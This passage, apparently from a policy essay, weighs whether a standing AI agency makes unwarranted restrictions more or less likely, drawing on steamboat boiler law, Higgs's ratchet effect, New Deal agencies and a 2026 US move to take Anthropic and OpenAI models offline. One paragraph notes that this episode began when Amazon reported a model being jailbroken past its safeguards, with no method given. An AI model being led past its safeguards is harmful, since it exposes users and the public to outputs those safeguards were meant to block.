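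That trend was already strongly downwards. Explosions had fallen 90%, from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, as builders improved their machinery. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. If so, the safety benefit of that research is a good example of u, the benefit of information that doesn't depend on restricting anyone. Their statistics can't confirm this because they measure the effect of the laws, not of the research, and cover only eight years under the 1852 law.

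Congress passed its strictest steamboat law when it knew most about boilers. More knowledge therefore came with more restriction, but the restriction worked. A law that prevents most explosions is probably warranted, so it adds little to h. Boat owners also benefited, because they got two changes they had asked for. The government took over the cost of inspections, and Congress repealed the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

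The later history favours the skeptics more. The 1852 law created the Steamboat Inspection Service, and the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that Congress steadily strengthened the service's authority, mostly after further disasters. The worst was the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865, which killed more than 1,500 people. In 1871 Congress gave the service central control of inspections and broad power to make safety rules. Once a prepared agency existed, each disaster gave Congress an occasion to enlarge it. The Franklin Institute, which had only done research, gained no such powers.

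### Higgs as a witness for both sides

Robert Higgs studied crises on a much larger scale in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to a summary of the book on the economics website Econlib, the US government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. Its powers shrank after each crisis, but never to their earlier level. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. Econlib describes the same pattern in the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

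Supporters of capacity building can point out that the government was small before the first of these crises, and that this did not stop it from expanding its powers. In 1914 it spent less than 2% of national income and employed about 402,000 civilians, most of them in the Post Office. FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (Higgs, 1999) describes how the government then took over the railways, telephones and telegraphs and created more than 5,000 agencies to mobilise the country for war.

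Rockoff (1998) found similar evidence from the Depression in *By Way of Analogy*, which asked whether existing agencies had used the emergency to expand. He reasoned that if ambitious officials were responsible for the growth of government, established agencies that served the public directly should have grown a great deal. Instead, most of the new jobs were in new agencies, or in departments such as the Treasury that did work for the new agencies. The Post Office's staff grew by only 6.2% between 1933 and 1938. This is evidence against Niskanen's model and for the view that a government in a crisis will build whatever offices it lacks. But Rockoff counted jobs and spending, which he acknowledged are poor measures of power.

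Opponents can point to what remained after each crisis. Most of the First World War's economic agencies had closed by the end of 1920, but some powers survived in permanent departments such as State, Labor and Treasury. The Espionage Act of 1917 also stayed in force, and officials used it in the Second World War to bar scores of newspapers from the mail. President Roosevelt's government modelled its response to the Depression on the controls of 1917 and 1918. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs adds that the effect also works through people, since many who served in wartime Washington kept their contacts and their taste for power when they returned to private life.

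A standing AI agency might therefore matter most because it could make emergency powers last. A crisis measure run by a temporary committee may end when the committee does, whereas an established office would have staff to administer the measure and ask for its renewal.

A restriction can therefore become less likely and still do more harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. An unprepared government responds with a restriction half of the time, but drops it quickly, so the restriction costs $1 billion. A prepared government imposes one only 30% of the time, but gives the power to a standing agency, and the restriction lasts long enough to cost $3 billion.

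| | Probability of restriction | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 10% × 50% = 5% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Prepared | 10% × 30% = 3% | $3 billion | $90 million |

Here h is negative (−2%), as supporters of capacity predict, yet expected harm rises by $40 million. The figures are invented, and capacity could equally well make restrictions shorter. But a negative h settles the argument only if R is no higher with the institution than without it.

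Higgs shows that crises enlarge governments but doesn't compare prepared and unprepared governments in the same crisis, so neither side can use his work to determine the sign of h. Rockoff found that economists had championed virtually all the New Deal reforms before the Depression began, drawing on foreign experiments and publishing their findings in journals. Proposals for stricter rules can therefore be ready even if no government office has prepared them. Someone who blocks an AI agency to keep licensing plans out of the next crisis would also have to stop think tanks and legislators from writing them.

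### Could the government have avoided the improvisation of 2026?

The most relevant recent case is from June 2026, when Washington restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that some experts thought better preparation could have prevented the scramble.

The trouble with Anthropic began after Amazon reported a problem with jailbreaking, or tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards. Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge when a jailbreak was serious enough to concern the government. A source familiar with the events told Axios that a common severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Officials could have used the scale to rate the flaw and, if it was moderate, given Anthropic a deadline to fix it.

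Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed a lack of expertise. He said that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government, and that the US testing centre had been underfunded and "sidelined". His support for more expertise is significant because libertarians are usually among the first to object to new regulators. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, thought the administration was right to try to set rules in the circumstances, but said "we should never have been here".

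A severity scale would plausibly have helped, since the dispute was partly about a technical question that testers could have answered. But the only direct evidence that it would have prevented the controls is one unnamed person's opinion. The testing centre's lack of influence over the controls suggests otherwise, because officials who paid little attention to a small testing body might have done the same with a large one. Under the Biden administration's reporting duty, which Trump had abolished, officials would have received companies' own test results, including those on jailbreaks, but Axios doesn't suggest that the duty came with a severity scale.

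A scale could also have made restriction more likely. Once officials had published a threshold for unacceptable flaws, they would have found it hard to let a company release a model that exceeded it, even if they had other reasons to think the model was safe. Whether a scale lowers h therefore depends on where the threshold is and whether officials may make exceptions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed that the process had gone badly. He called it "very productive" and expected to learn from this first attempt. He had good reason to be polite, since OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

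### Leaving it to courts and existing agencies

The skeptics would rely on existing law instead of an AI agency. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that general rules about negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation already cover most harms from new technology. For instance, a company can be liable for defamation, like any other publisher, if it learns that its chatbot is spreading a damaging falsehood about someone and does nothing. Dickinson wants innovation to go ahead by default and legal restrictions to follow demonstrated harm.

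He uses elevators as a cautionary tale. Courts dealt with early accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules on matters such as the strength of ropes. In 1901 Minnesota required elevators to have licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The next year, a union of elevator operators in St Paul campaigned to keep unlicensed people out of the job. The licensing rule is a small example of a safety rule that also protected those already in the business.

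Dickinson accepts that AI will strain the existing system, because courts may be unable to trace an accident to anyone's mistake. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, even a detailed investigation may not have been enough to separate poor human supervision from faults in the sensors or software. He thinks courts can adapt, and that not every accident victim is entitled to compensation.

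This is a strong case for ordinary accidents, but a weaker one where the harm could exceed what the responsible company can pay. The 1838 steamboat law, for example, made it easier to sue after an explosion, but few people did, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Frontier AI companies are far richer, though a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them too. Courts also need evidence, and companies that avoid writing down dangers leave less of it. A reporting duty could therefore make Dickinson's preferred system work better.

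His history also supports part of the reply to the foothold objection. He says that since the printing press, the urge to pass new laws about new technology has been almost inevitable, and he asks lawmakers to resist it. If he is right about the urge, a country with no AI office should still expect a burst of legislation after a scandal, unless its legislators follow his advice.

Existing powers can also be restrictive. The Commerce Department used general export law to force Anthropic's models offline, and California's Attorney General is using general laws on nuisance and unfair competition to seek control over OpenAI's practices. If a legislature refuses to create an AI office, these powers remain, and the officials who use them may know little about AI.

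### What comparison could settle the sign?

Measuring h after a crisis requires comparing governments that faced the same alarm with different amounts of capacity. The existing comparisons are suggestive at best. Britain had a much larger testing body than the United States in 2026, yet the United States, not Britain, forced models offline. But the United States also had legal power over the American companies that make those models, which Britain lacked. The European Union had adopted far more of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures than the United States, but it had also given its AI Office power to restrict models from the start. The first comparison seems to support the reply and the second the objection, but neither isolates the effect of capacity.

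Another difficulty is finding a comparison country that the crisis did not affect. Sweden stayed neutral in the Second World War, and in the comments on a post at Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen said that the crisis had not moved it off its long-run trend, which he thought contradicted Higgs. Another commenter had already pointed out that Sweden was hardly isolated, since it had dealt with both sides. An AI scare would spread even more easily, and a country without an accident of its own might still copy its neighbours' laws.

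American states would make a better comparison, because they share a federal government and similar courts, and some have AI offices while others don't. A researcher could record the share of states with an unwarranted restriction before and after a national scandal, and subtract one change from the other. Suppose the share rises from 10% to 25% in states with an office and from 5% to 30% in states without one. The offices' effect on the response to the scandal is then

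(25% − 10%) − (30% − 5%) = −10 percentage points.

This would favour the reply if the two groups would otherwise have reacted alike, but that is doubtful because states that create AI offices probably like regulation more. Accidental closures would help with this problem. If a testing body shut because of an unrelated budget dispute, much as the federal cybersecurity law lapsed during the 2025 shutdown, we could infer little from its absence about legislators' views on AI.

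Comparing sectors within one country would give more cases. Historians could collect accidents in fields such as shipping, aviation, medicine and finance, and note whether a body without regulatory powers was already gathering information in each field. Experts who didn't know which fields had such a body would then judge, with hindsight, which restrictions had been warranted. If 50% of responses were unwarranted in fields without such a body and 30% in fields with one, a study would need about 90 accidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a large project, but it needs far fewer cases than the 1,500 offices required to show that the risk is below 0.2%.

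Such a study should also record how long each restriction lasted, since a prepared agency might restrict less often but for longer. It should include years without a crisis, because Ball expected an idle office to cause trouble then.
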